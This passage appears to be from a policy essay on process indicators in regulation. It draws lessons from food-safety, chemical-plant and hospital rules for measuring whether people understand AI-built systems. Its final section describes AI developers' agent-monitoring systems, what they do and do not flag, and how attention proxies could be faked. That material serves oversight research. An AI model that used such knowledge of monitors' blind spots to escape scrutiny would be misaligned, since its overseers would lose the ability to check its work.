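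The employer must also write operating procedures for startup, normal operation, emergency shutdown and other phases. These give the operating limits, the consequences of crossing them and the steps for getting back within them. The employer must certify every year that the procedures are current and accurate. A non-binding appendix to the rule recommends that instructions at computer-controlled plants explain the logic of the software and how it relates to the equipment, because operators may not be able to work this out for themselves.

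A procedure that was right last year may be dangerous after the plant changes. The employer therefore needs written procedures for managing every change except replacing a part with one that meets the same specification. Before making a change, the employer has to consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, how long it will last, who must authorize it, and whether the operating procedures need to change too. The employer must also inform and train the workers whose jobs the change affects before the process starts up again. The appendix counts revisions to computer programs as changes and warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes.

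Management of change is the part of PSM that most resembles code review at a software company. The main difference is probably the number of changes. A chemical plant can shut down a unit while its staff learn about a new valve, but an AI developer's agents may change the code many times in an afternoon.

### Proving that a worker understood

The training clause, 29 CFR 1910.119(g), comes closer to a comprehension requirement than anything in the juice rule. Workers must be trained in the process and its operating procedures before operating it, with refresher training at least every three years. The employer must ascertain that each worker "has received and understood the training," and record the worker's identity, the date and "the means used to verify that the employee understood the training." Contractors who do maintenance, repair or specialty work around the process must document the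 same things about their own employees.

The clause does not list acceptable means. In a letter, OSHA (1993) gave written tests, oral examinations and simulation exercises as examples, but left the choice to employers because operations vary in complexity and workers in experience. The recipient had asked whether OSHA intended workers to risk losing their jobs over the tests. OSHA replied that it had no authority to intervene in such decisions. It said it would be regrettable for anyone to lose a job over a single failed test, but that it was essential to allow only people who had shown they could work safely into jobs affecting hazardous processes.

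The appendix goes further than the letter. It advises employers to write measurable learning goals before training begins, including what workers must do to demonstrate competence, under what conditions, and what performance is acceptable. It suggests simulated control panels on which workers can practice responding when something goes wrong. If workers know less than expected, it advises the employer to revise the training, repeat it or offer refreshers more often. An operator who brings a simulated process back under control has given better evidence of competence than one who has passed a multiple-choice quiz, but both would satisfy the letter's description.

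An inspector can learn only a limited amount from the record. The clause requires the employer to record how it verified understanding, but not the questions, answers, score or pass mark. An entry such as "written test, March 3" would look the same whether the test was demanding or the trainer had read out the answers beforehand. The employer also chooses and grades the test. The entry is evidence only of what someone knew in March, and the next refresher may be three years away.

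The clause also concerns understanding of the training, which is different from understanding of the plant. If the hazard analysis missed a dangerous reaction, the procedures and the training will probably omit it too. Every operator could then pass an honest test without anyone at the plant knowing about the danger. A regulator who examined only the training records would therefore be checking whether workers had learned the company's view of the risks.

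The clause also covers only employees who operate the process. A separate provision requires training for the company's own maintenance staff, but no record of how the employer checked their understanding. The clause does not require the engineers who design a process or the managers who approve changes to pass any check. At an AI developer, the understanding of engineers and managers would matter most.

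### Who checks the evidence

Employers do much of the checking under PSM themselves. At least every three years, an employer must certify that it has evaluated its own compliance through an audit by at least one person who knows the process, who can be an employee. The employer must document its response to each finding, show that it corrected any deficiencies, and keep its two most recent audit reports. Workers provide another check, since the employer must consult them about the hazard analyses and let them see the results. The employer cannot use trade secrecy to withhold necessary information from the people who do the analyses and audits, although it can make them sign confidentiality agreements.

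Food processors must let government officials review their records. Both the juice rule and PSM were still in force in mid-2026, and the eCFR shows only minor amendments to the juice rule since 2001, made in 2015. The most detailed findings on how well inspectors did their job come from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, but they are much older and describe the first years of HACCP.

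By 2001, when GAO published *Federal Oversight of Seafood Does Not Sufficiently Protect Consumers*, the FDA was inspecting seafood firms every year, up from an average of once every four years. Its inspectors generally chose one or two products to examine at each firm. But GAO estimated that in the three FDA districts that produced the most seafood, the firm was not processing the chosen product during 48% of inspections in fiscal year 1999, so the inspector could only review the paperwork for it. The FDA's manual advised inspectors to go back, but they generally did not, and district officials said they lacked the resources.

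Part of the problem was that the visits were unannounced. A surprise visit prevents a firm from staging good practice, but the production line may be idle when the inspector arrives.

Reviewing paperwork still has some value, since FDA inspectors found many problems with the plans themselves. Of 2,470 products that needed a HACCP plan in 1999, 542 did not have one, and 1,080 of the other 1,928 had plans with serious deficiencies, such as failing to identify a dangerous toxin. Only about a third of the products that needed a plan had one without serious deficiencies. The FDA responded that its grading was rigorous and that firms needed time. The share of plans with all the required parts had risen from 31% in 1998 to 44% in 1999.

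But inspectors cannot tell from paperwork alone whether a firm does what it writes down. In its seafood guidance, the FDA explained that reviewing records discourages fraud and lets an inspector compare them with the practices in the plant. When the line is idle, the inspector has much less to compare. Even honest records can be wrong if the instruments behind them are inaccurate. In about 30% of the inspection reports that GAO sampled, inspectors had found instruments, such as cooler thermometers, that the firm had not calibrated properly.

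The FDA did not always act quickly when inspectors found serious violations. Its procedures allowed 15 working days to approve a warning letter, but in 2000 approval took an average of 73 days. The agency later made some improvements. In a 2004 follow-up on imported seafood, GAO reported that the FDA was inspecting more foreign firms. The FDA also wrote a manual, *Juice HACCP Regulator Training*, to teach inspectors how to assess a juice company's compliance.

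Meat and poultry inspectors had far more opportunity to observe plants. GAO's *Meat and Poultry* (2002) reports that about 7,500 inspectors covered roughly 5,000 plants, with about 3,400 examining carcasses on slaughter lines and 4,100 overseeing HACCP. But they lacked the scientific expertise to judge the HACCP plans, and specialist teams had reviewed only about 1% of plants in depth. The USDA had begun to train officers who could assess the science, but it had only 32, about 6% of the number it needed.

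Inspectors also missed simpler problems. When the USDA sampled plants in three districts, it found that inspectors in about 91% of them had failed to document deficiencies in basic requirements, such as records to support the hazard analysis. Inspectors documented no HACCP violations in 55% of plants during 2001. This figure surprised the USDA officials GAO showed it to, and one said that inspectors who found nothing for a whole year might not understand their responsibilities. A regulator who looked only at the number of documented violations could have concluded that these plants were the best.

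Plants did not always fix the problems that were found, either. One plant had 109 repeat violations. In the three districts where GAO studied enforcement, the USDA put nearly all its suspensions on hold so that plants could keep operating while they fixed the problem. Its guidance limited these holds to 90 days, but they lasted ten months on average.

The USDA had better evidence about the product than the FDA did. It had measured bacteria in meat before HACCP began and kept testing for *Salmonella* afterwards, while GAO found that the FDA had no comparable data for seafood. Under July 2002 USDA guidance, a plant that failed two consecutive sets of *Salmonella* tests had to reassess its plan, and specialists would then review the plan in depth. This directed scarce expertise to the plans most likely to be bad, but it could not identify a poor plan at a plant that had so far avoided those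 failures by luck.

### Making competence checkable

Comparing the pasteurizer log with the PSM training record suggests how a competence duty could produce better evidence. The log contains a measurement that an inspector can check against a limit the company set in advance, while the training record contains a name, a date and the type of test. If PSM applied the juice rule's standard to training records, employers would have to keep the test questions, the worker's answers and a pass mark they had set beforehand. An inspector would then have grounds to challenge a test that seemed too easy.

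The rules also have to specify who must be trained and when. The juice rule lists the tasks that require HACCP training, so an inspector can ask who reviewed last Tuesday's log and whether that person was qualified. PSM requires workers to be trained before they start on a process or work with a change to it, so an inspector can ask whether the workers affected by a recent change were trained before startup.

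Failing must also have a consequence. In the juice example, the company holds back the juice until someone has dealt with the problem. PSM specifies little about what an employer must do with a worker who fails a test, though the OSHA letter implies that the worker should not be working on the process yet.

Finally, someone other than the employer needs to check the employer's test of its workers. The fish inspectors could not do their check if the firm was not processing the right fish that day, but an inspector can test workers' understanding of a process even when the line is idle. An inspector could choose a few workers whose records show that they passed, question them about an alarm or a recent change, and compare their answers with the employer's grades. This would serve the same purpose as the daily check of the juice company's temperature recorder against a mercury thermometer. The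 inspectors would need the kind of expertise that the USDA's inspectors lacked.

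## Do good plans and good process scores go with fewer accidents?

Records showing that a firm plans and that its workers know their jobs are worth collecting only if firms with good records also harm fewer people. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some have compared firms before and after a management-based rule took effect, ideally alongside firms that the rule did not cover. Others have checked whether organizations with better scores on a process indicator do less harm.

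### Pollution planning laws

In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals like the one in Massachusetts. Other states did not, so researchers could compare the two groups. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) studied just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over several years. Releases of toxic chemicals fell by more at the plants that had to plan. Coglianese and Nash report the difference in releases as nearly 60,000 pounds. For comparison, the average plant in a related study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (Bui, 2011), released about 252,000 pounds a year. The plants that had to plan were also more likely to cut pollution at its source, for example by changing an ingredient instead of treating the waste.

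Bennear's study is good evidence that a planning requirement can change an outcome, but the states chose for themselves whether to pass a law. Comparing changes over time accounts for constant differences between states, but not for new pressure, such as public anger about pollution, that arises at the same time as the law.

Bui studied many kinds of state pollution prevention programs and found that average releases were more than 39% lower after a state adopted one. That simple before-and-after comparison is misleading, because once she allowed for the year, the industry and the individual plant, she could attribute a fall of only about 12% to the programs. The effect ranged from 24% in states that adopted programs early to 5% in those that adopted them late.

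*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011), a later version of the study, followed nearly 6,500 plants for 16 years and estimated that state programs reduced releases by 11% to 15%. Most of these programs offered advice, training, grants or awards, so the result provides little evidence about compulsory planning. Some states charged filing fees or penalized plants that failed to report, but these measures changed releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. Coglianese and Lazer's model would predict a similar pattern.

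Bui and Kapon also found that advice spread through industries to plants in states without programs. If ideas prompted by planning laws spread in the same way, Bennear's comparison plants would have improved too, and her estimate of the effect would be too low.

A more serious problem is that plants report their own releases to the federal inventory that Bui used, and regulators cannot verify the figures. Bui found that filing fees tended to raise reported releases, which she thinks could reflect more careful reporting. A planning law might also make a plant count more carefully, which would hide some of its progress, or it might teach the plant to calculate its releases in a way that makes them look smaller.

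There is less evidence on how long the benefits last. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* cites Bennear's study, among others, in warning that the effect on firms' behavior may be hard to sustain. Firms tend to find the easy savings when they write their first plan. After that, planning can become what the report calls a paperwork exercise, at least for some firms.

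Voluntary management programs have produced weaker results. Coglianese and Nash describe a study by Jason Scott Johnston of a federal program for metal finishers, which about 300 firms joined. The firms had greatly reduced their pollution since 1992, but many of the improvements came before the program started in 1998. In another study, Richard Andrews and colleagues surveyed managers at 3,200 manufacturing plants about their own plants' performance. Plants that had adopted environmental management systems because their customers insisted reported more progress on energy use, recycling and spills than plants without such systems, but did not differ significantly in other areas.

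### Juice and chicken

The clearest result for food comes from the FDA's juice rule. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, applied difference-in-differences to federal records of foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008. This method compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. Minor and Parrett estimated that the rule prevented 462 to 508 juice-related illnesses a year and that its benefits compared favorably with its cost.

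The largest juice companies had to comply by January 2002 and small ones a year later, according to Food Safety Magazine. The estimate therefore covers several years under the rule, but it is a yearly average, so it does not show whether the effect grew or faded.

It also cannot show how much of the improvement came from planning, because the rule also requires a 5-log reduction, which is a performance standard. To comply, a company that had never treated its juice had to buy a pasteurizer or something equivalent, and killing the germs would have prevented illness even without a hazard analysis. When the FDA issued the rule, the NFPA, an industry group, said in a statement published by Just Food that requiring every company to pasteurize or use an equivalent treatment would work better than requiring HACCP alone.

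The FDA (1998) had also proposed a labeling rule with the same standard as the HACCP rule, to take effect much sooner. Some customers may have stopped buying untreated juice because of the labels.

One or two large outbreaks before the rule could also account for a large part of the total effect, which is around 500 illnesses a year. In 1999, a single outbreak linked to unpasteurized orange juice sickened several hundred people in the United States and Canada.

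The USDA introduced planning requirements and limits on *Salmonella* together for meat and poultry, so the same difficulty arises. Its tests offer some evidence about the two combined. Before HACCP, about 20% of broiler chicken carcasses tested positive for *Salmonella*. The share was 11.5% in 2002 but rose to 16.3% by 2005, although every plant still had to have a HACCP plan. In 2006 the USDA announced that it would concentrate its testing on the plants with the worst results and publish more about plants' performance. By 2008 the share was about 7%.

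The USDA did not choose plants for these tests at random, so the figures do not measure how common *Salmonella* was in the national supply. They also do not count illnesses, which depend partly on how people handle and cook the chicken. Even so, the existence of plans does not easily explain the rise and fall, because plants had plans throughout. The figures fit better with the idea that plants paid more attention when the USDA did.

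### Chemical accidents

OSHA's PSM rule does not require employers to report accidents to the agency, so researchers have had to look elsewhere for data on its effects. They have mainly used data from the Risk Management Program, a related rule that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in 1996. It requires plants to follow much the same safety practices as PSM, estimate the worst accident that could affect their neighbors, name the person responsible for managing the risk, and send the EPA a summary that includes their accidents over the previous five years.

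OSHA predicted that its PSM rule would cut accidents by 80% within five years. The EPA thought this optimistic. It assumed that PSM would cut accidents by 50%, and that its own rule would cut them by another 25% of the original total.

*Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* (Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues, 2007) followed 10,446 plants that filed reports both in 1999–2000 and in 2004–2005. Reported accidents fell significantly between the two filings, by close to the 25% that the EPA had credited to its rule. But almost all of the decline was in accidents that injured workers and contractors. Accidents with consequences outside the plant, the EPA's main concern, did not decline, and accidents were about as severe as before.

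The team also put a dollar value on the changes, using the EPA's 1996 figures of $5.4 million per death and $19,000 per injury.

| | First filing | Second filing | Yearly benefit, in 1996 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 32 | 47 | −$16.2 million |
| Injuries on site | 1,667 | 1,447 | $0.8 million |
| Property damage on site | $891 million | $825 million | $13.3 million |

Together these come to a loss of about $2 million a year, which Kleindorfer and colleagues describe as close to zero. The EPA's original forecast, scaled to the number of plants that filed, was a benefit of $32 million to $40 million a year.

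The estimate is fragile. Deaths make up most of it, and a single explosion can kill 15 people, as many as the whole increase. The property figures also depend on a few large accidents. The team had no control group because the rule applied to every plant that held enough of a listed chemical. The plants' reports go back only to 1994, two years after PSM began, so nobody can say how many accidents there were before it. The plants' stocks of dangerous chemicals and the industry's output both grew over the same period, so accidents might have become more common without the rules.

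But even the decline in worker injuries may not be real. Kleindorfer and colleagues think plants may have changed which injuries they reported, which could explain some or all of the improvement. Changes in reporting have affected injury rates before. In the mid-1980s, OSHA began enforcing its record-keeping rules more strictly and issued the largest fines for such violations in its history. The injury rate reported by makers of organic chemicals rose from 0.27 in 1985 to 0.40 in 1988, and the work is unlikely to have become that much more dangerous so quickly.

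Some of the rule's effects would not appear in these accident figures. The number of plants filing fell from 15,145 to 12,065, partly because firms kept smaller stocks of dangerous chemicals or switched to safer ones. Some water treatment plants, for example, stopped using chlorine gas. These changes could improve safety more than any improvement in planning. But a study cited by the National Academies found that some smaller firms avoided the rule by storing chemicals off-site, sometimes in unsafe conditions.

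EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) would drop requirements for which the agency sees no specific evidence of benefit, including parts of a 2024 expansion of the program. The change was still a proposal in August, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. EPA argues that existing prevention programs are sufficient because reported accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. *EPN Comments on Risk Management Programs* (2026), written by former regulators and scientists for the Environmental Protection Network, disputes this. The group's summary of its comments notes that the figures predate the main provisions of the 2024 rule, and that 335 accidents in those ten years had effects beyond the plant.

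The 45% fall is large enough to take seriously, but like the earlier decline, it has no comparison group, so we cannot tell whether the existing rules caused it or whether stricter ones would have prevented more accidents. The 335 accidents do not resolve this either, because no one knows how many of them better planning would have prevented.

The National Academies concluded that claims about the merits of different types of rule are "too often anecdotal." *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, a review by Bennear and Coglianese that also covers other flexible approaches, describes the gains as "marginal and at times only potential." The studies above mostly support that judgment, showing modest benefits for pollution and food and no clear benefit for major chemical accidents.

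Bennear could detect an effect because thousands of plants report pounds of chemicals every year. Major accidents are rare, so even a rule that prevented a third of them might not show up in the data for years. Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based rules where outcomes are hard to measure, which is also where it is hardest to find out whether the rules work. Regulators there have to rely on process indicators, so they need to know whether the indicators are any good.

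### The refinery with a falling injury rate

OSHA's process safety management (PSM) standard had been in force for 13 years when, on March 23, 2005, a cloud of hydrocarbon vapor escaped at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, and spread around an idling truck. According to ISHN's *OSHA process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, an article in a safety trade magazine, no alarm sounded before the cloud exploded, killing 15 people and seriously injuring 180.

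BP asked an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its US refineries. The panel reported in 2007 that BP had emphasized and greatly improved personal safety, meaning the prevention of ordinary workplace injuries. But BP had not emphasized process safety, meaning the prevention of large leaks, fires and explosions. The panel said BP took its falling injury rate as a sign that both were under control, which gave it a "false sense of confidence."

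BP's assumption was plausible. A company that takes care over ladders and gloves might well take care over pressure valves too, and many safety managers still believe that the same habits prevent both kinds of accident. Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007) tested this belief in *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* by comparing the accident reports that plants sent to the EPA with the injury and illness rates that the same plants reported to OSHA for 1996 to 2000. Address errors and other gaps made it laborious to link the two sets of records, but they matched 1,086 plants.

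At first sight, the results were the opposite of what BP had assumed. Plants that had suffered an accident involving a death, an evacuation, environmental harm or major property damage had ordinary injury rates 24% lower than other plants. The team plausibly attributed this to differences between industries. Poultry processors have many ordinary injuries but hold few dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants are the reverse.

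After the team adjusted for how much of each dangerous chemical a plant held, the reversed relationship disappeared, but they found no reliable relationship in the expected direction either. Plants with very high injury rates, above 10 a year for every 100 full-time workers, may have had more chemical accidents involving injuries, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The study did not support the idea that a low injury rate means a low risk of a major accident.

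The rarity of accidents limits this study as well. Only 53 of the matched plants had an accident in the more serious category, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. Among all the plants in the EPA's data, about one in 50 had such an accident in five years. At that rate a typical plant would have one every 250 years, so a manager could spend a whole career there without learning from experience whether its precautions were adequate.

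Companies also have a more immediate financial incentive to prevent falls than to prevent explosions. Elliott and colleagues note that fewer injuries soon reduce a company's workers' compensation costs, while the savings from preventing an explosion are uncertain and distant.

A survey of management practices can predict ordinary injuries. Elliott and colleagues describe one, developed by Carder and Ragan, whose scores at 12 facilities closely matched the facilities' injury rates over three years. The mistake at Texas City was using an indicator of one kind of harm to judge another.

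### Pairs and tiers

A better set of indicators would start from the accident a company wants to prevent and work backward. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had set out a way to do this in *Developing Process Safety Indicators* (HSG254), a 2006 guide it wrote with the chemical industry's trade association. A company identifies how a serious accident could happen, lists the safeguards that prevent it, and chooses two indicators for each important safeguard. The leading indicator shows whether people are doing the work that keeps the safeguard in order, and the lagging indicator shows whether the safeguard has failed. The HSE calls this pairing "dual assurance."

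Suppose a fuel tank has an alarm to warn operators when the level gets too high. The leading indicator might be the share of alarm tests that technicians completed on time. The lagging indicator might be how often the alarm failed to sound when it should have, in a test or in normal use. This lagging indicator still gives warning of an explosion, because an alarm can fail many times before a tank overflows and the fuel ignites.

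Tracking both test completion and alarm failures helps a company catch problems that it would miss by tracking only one. If technicians test every alarm on time but alarms keep failing, the tests may be too infrequent, or the technicians may be testing the wrong thing. If the tests are months late and no alarm has failed, the company has probably been lucky.

The American Petroleum Institute (API) first published its Recommended Practice 754 in 2010, after the federal investigators of the Texas City explosion called for common indicators. It sorts events and activities into four tiers, with the most serious at the top.

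| Tier | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the greatest consequences | A leak that kills a worker |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A small leak that injures a worker without keeping them off work |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Pressure rises above its safe limit and a relief valve opens |
| 4 | How well people carry out the plant's management system | Inspections overdue, training completed on time |

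Tiers 1 and 2 are outcome indicators, and Tier 4 consists of process indicators, which would include the worker training records that PSM requires. The design assumes that problems in the lower tiers tends to come before problems in the upper ones, so a plant can act on many small signals instead of waiting for a disaster.

This is a reasonable assumption for some of the measures. A relief valve opening is often a step toward a major release, and a Tier 2 leak may differ from a Tier 1 leak mainly in how much escaped or whether anyone was nearby. The connection is weaker for Tier 4 measures, since a plant can complete all its training on time and still train people badly.

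There is little public evidence on whether the lower tiers predict the upper ones. API intends companies to report the top two tiers publicly and to use the lower two mainly within the company, because useful measures in the lower tiers vary from plant to plant. This is sensible for managing a plant, but it leaves outsiders without the data to test the assumption. The counts can also be ambiguous, since a rise in reported near misses may mean that a plant's equipment is getting worse or that its workers have become more willing to report problems.

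Elliott and colleagues found that a low rate of small accidents was very little help in predicting large ones, contrary to what many people had expected. This is a warning about the API's lower-tier measures, although ordinary injuries are not one of its tiers. Lower-tier measures of events that can lead to a major release should be better predictors, but somebody still has to check.

### What hospitals found when they could count the deaths

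Hospitals provide a better test because, unlike refinery explosions, deaths in hospital are common. Medicare, the US government's health insurance program for older people, publishes scores that show how often hospitals provide recommended care, such as giving aspirin to patients who arrive with a heart attack. These scores are process indicators, and researchers can use Medicare's records to compare them with death rates.

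Rachel Werner and Eric Bradlow compared process scores with death rates at 3,657 hospitals in *Relationship Between Medicare's Hospital Compare Performance Measures and Mortality Rates* (2006), adjusting the death rates for how sick the patients were. Among heart attack patients, the death rate within 30 days was about 0.6 percentage points lower at a hospital with a process score at the 75th percentile than at one at the 25th, or about six fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. For heart failure, the difference was at most 0.2 points.

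Another study from the same year, *Hospital Quality for Acute Myocardial Infarction* by Elizabeth Bradley and colleagues, examined heart attack care at 962 hospitals. The process scores together explained only about 6% of the variation in 30-day death rates between hospitals.

The recommended treatments did work. A large trial in the 1980s had shown that aspirin reduces deaths after a heart attack by about a fifth. But most hospitals were already giving it to most patients, so the scores did little to distinguish good hospitals from poor ones. The scores also left out much of what did distinguish them, such as how quickly staff noticed that a patient was getting worse.

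Six fewer deaths per 1,000 patients is still a worthwhile gain. But a patient who chose a hospital by its score would get much less protection than the evidence for aspirin might suggest, and a regulator who used the score to find dangerous hospitals would miss many of them.

Medicare also tried paying for better scores. *The Long-Term Effect of Premier Pay for Performance on Patient Outcomes* (Jha et al., 2012) compared 252 hospitals that could earn bonuses, largely for scoring well on recommended care, with more than 3,000 that could not. An earlier study had found that scores rose somewhat faster at the hospitals with bonuses. After six years, about 11.8% of patients at the bonus hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 11.7% at the others. Death rates had fallen at about the same pace in both groups.

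A target can also change the thing it measures. Medicare once scored hospitals on how many of their pneumonia patients received antibiotics within four hours of arrival. Doctors often cannot confirm pneumonia that quickly, so the safest way to meet the target was to give antibiotics to anyone who might have it. Manreet Kanwar and colleagues (2007) compared patients at one hospital before and after the target. Among patients admitted with a diagnosis of pneumonia, the share who turned out to have it fell from about 76% to 59%. This was only one hospital, but critics elsewhere raised the same concern. Medicare extended the limit to six hours and later dropped the measure.

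### Three tests for a process indicator

Before using a process indicator to judge firms, a regulator should be able to explain how a bad score leads to harm. This is easy for a juice company, because if the pasteurizer is too cool, germs survive and people drink them. It would have been very hard for BP's injury rate, because nobody could have explained how preventing sprained ankles would keep vapor inside a refinery's pipes, except by appealing to a general culture of care. The National Academies warns of a "streetlight effect," in which regulators choose an intermediate goal because it is easy to measure. Writing down each step between the score and the harm makes this mistake easier to spot, because the steps that nobody can measure are included.

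Regulators also need evidence that organizations with better scores do less harm. A convincing explanation of why a score should matter is not enough, as the modest results for hospital scores show. The evidence must also come from the level at which the regulator will use the indicator. A trial of aspirin on patients does not show that hospitals with better aspirin scores are safer, and a finding about a whole industry may be weak evidence about a single plant.

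When the harm is too rare to count, the regulator can compare the indicator with an earlier failure, such as an alarm that did not sound. This helps only if that failure can itself lead to the harm. Otherwise it is just another doubtful proxy. The agency that oversees offshore drilling in the United States has begun to collect reports of near misses, and the National Academies suggests that analyzing them could show which events are linked closely enough to disasters to serve as proxies.

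Finally, the indicator has to stay accurate once firms have something to gain from a good score. A comparison made before firms were judged by the indicator cannot show this, because they had no reason yet to manipulate it. The National Academies describes firms that satisfy a test without addressing the underlying problem, and organizations that distort or invent the data they collect about themselves. Some people in the offshore industry call it "pencil-whipping" when a company writes lengthy management system documents that have little to do with what the company does.

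One defense is to keep some measures out of the rule and check whether they move in the same direction as the measures in it. If the share of workers who pass a test rises every year while alarm failures stay the same, the test is probably getting easier or the workers are getting better at passing it. The regulator also has to compare the indicators with outcomes again after the rule takes effect, at least for a sample of firms, because an indicator that was accurate when chosen may not be a few years later.

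## How can human understanding of AI-built systems be measured?

To find out whether teams that understand their work have fewer failures, a regulator needs a way to measure understanding. The least direct measures count how much of the work AI does, which matters here only because people find it harder to follow work they did not do themselves. More direct measures count signs of human attention, such as comments on a colleague's code. The most direct measures involve asking people to explain the work and checking whether their answers are right. AI developers mostly publish figures of the least direct kind.

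### What the developers publish

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. It measures automation on a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude "led" about 26% of this research in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

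To get these figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then researched how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated the tasks were.

On Epoch AI's scale, AI leads a task when it completes most of the work from a high-level request while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs." Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all three without understanding the work.

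Anthropic's oversight figures mostly describe its monitoring software. One system checks agents' actions before they are carried out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions. Another examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. Both systems look for dangerous actions, so neither is designed to flag harmless code that nobody at the company can explain.

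OpenAI publishes figures on how heavily its researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. OpenAI also uses an AI classifier to estimate how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them and how often a person has to step in. Of these figures, the intervention rate comes closest to measuring human understanding, but it is ambiguous even as a measure of supervision, since it could fall because agents need less help or because people have stopped watching them.

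OpenAI reports that its researchers post fewer requests for technical help in one of its main internal channels, and that one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting experiments. These changes may bear on understanding more than OpenAI's headline figures do. OpenAI takes them as a sign that agents are good at fixing problems with its research infrastructure, which may well be true. But a researcher whose agent quietly fixes a broken experiment might not learn why it broke, as they might have by taking it to a colleague. OpenAI's data cannot show how often researchers fail to learn this.

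Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects, including staff surveys, researcher headcount and the distribution of computing power. For oversight, they suggest that companies start with three that are fairly easy to collect: how researchers divide their time, how much AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and what AI systems have permission to do. Of the 14, retrospectives on past defects would take the most effort.

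Of the three easy measures, how researchers divide their time is the most relevant to understanding. If a team's agents produce three times as much code while its members still spend two hours a day checking it, each line gets a third of the checking time. However, this measure doesn't distinguish careful reading from scrolling.

Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics in combination because none of them tracks automation or its effects perfectly. If a company gave AI a larger role in high-stakes decisions and found more defects in AI-generated work, the combination would be more worrying than either trend alone. Bodkin and colleagues object that nobody knows what value of such a metric should make a company stop.

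### Signs of attention

Bodkin and colleagues suggest five kinds of attention proxy, which are meant to warn auditors that people may be losing track of the work. Most of them depend on transcripts of conversations between staff and their agents. For a team that uses agents to add documents to a model's training data, they might work like this:

- Specification measures how concrete the team's instructions were. "Remove duplicates and anything with a home address" shows more thought than "clean this up."
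- Interaction depth measures whether people questioned the agents, for instance about why the filter threw out a tenth of the files.
- Inspection measures how often and for how long people looked at what the agents produced.
- Documentation measures whether the write-up is complete and matches the script, and how much of it people revised.
- Review measures how often colleagues reviewed the code, how quickly, and how much they commented.

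Code review is a plausible indicator of understanding, because reviewers say that understanding a change is the hardest part of the job, according to a 2013 study that Bodkin and colleagues cite. But developers may be moving away from it. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent, placed the company on the third step of a scale of AI adoption, where software does much of the reviewing and people get involved only in exceptional cases. Counting review comments is not much use as a measure of human understanding once people have stopped reviewing.

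The other four proxies could still work at that point, but most need data that only the developer has, and nobody has piloted them. They also seem easy to fake. An engineer who knows that the company counts probing questions can ask an agent a few and ignore the answers.

### Review comments in public code

Since developers' own review records are private, Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Their data covered 224 organizations, including every public project from 179 AI developers and only the AI-related projects from 45 larger organizations, such as Google and Microsoft. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026.

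The study covered between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. A pull request is a proposed change that a project can merge into its code. The study counted only reviews and comments from the first eight weeks after submission, so that older pull requests had no extra time to collect them.

To identify AI-assisted changes, the team looked for traces such as the signature that some coding agents add to their work. They found traces in 17% of the pull requests submitted in the second quarter of 2026. The true share is probably higher, because some tools leave no traces and some projects' procedures erase them.

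About 80% of merged changes with no trace of AI were reviewed by a person other than the author, and this share held roughly steady throughout. For changes with traces of AI, the share was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the team weighted projects by number of contributors instead of number of changes, so a few busy projects may account for it.

Comments fell much more. In early 2024, reviewers left about four comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, the rate had dropped to 46% of that level for changes without traces of AI and to 36% for changes with them. The review rate could still hold steady because clicking "approve" without writing anything counts as a review.

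Reviewers may have written as many comments as before, even though the rate per line halved. The typical regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. If comments per line fell to 46% of their old level, that person's code would have received about 1.3 times as many comments as before (2.8 × 0.46). This calculation is rough because the two figures cover different groups of people, but it suggests that reviewers were spreading a similar effort over far more code.

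Whether people understood the code less well depends partly on what the extra lines were. The line counts include automatically generated files and code copied from other projects, which may need few comments. Automated reviewers, whose comments the study left out of the human count, may also have caught slips that people used to point out.

The fall in comment rates among changes without traces of AI is also hard to interpret. Reviewers may have been giving all changes less attention, or that group may have contained a lot of undetected AI-written code. New projects do not explain the trend, because comment rates fell similarly in 332 projects that were active in every quarter studied.

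Review was weakest for changes from "fleet operators", the team's term for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in some quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and fewer than 30% by the end of the study, though the drop was smaller among projects active throughout. Fleet operators' share of all merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. The team defined them by volume and did not check how much of their work AI had written.

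Bodkin and colleagues describe the fall in comments as "suggestive of reduced attention." They caution that open-source work differs from private research at the leading developers, and that neither steady nor worsening metrics prove whether comprehension is good or bad. In their scheme, a falling comment rate would be a reason to look more closely at a team.

### Asking people about their own work

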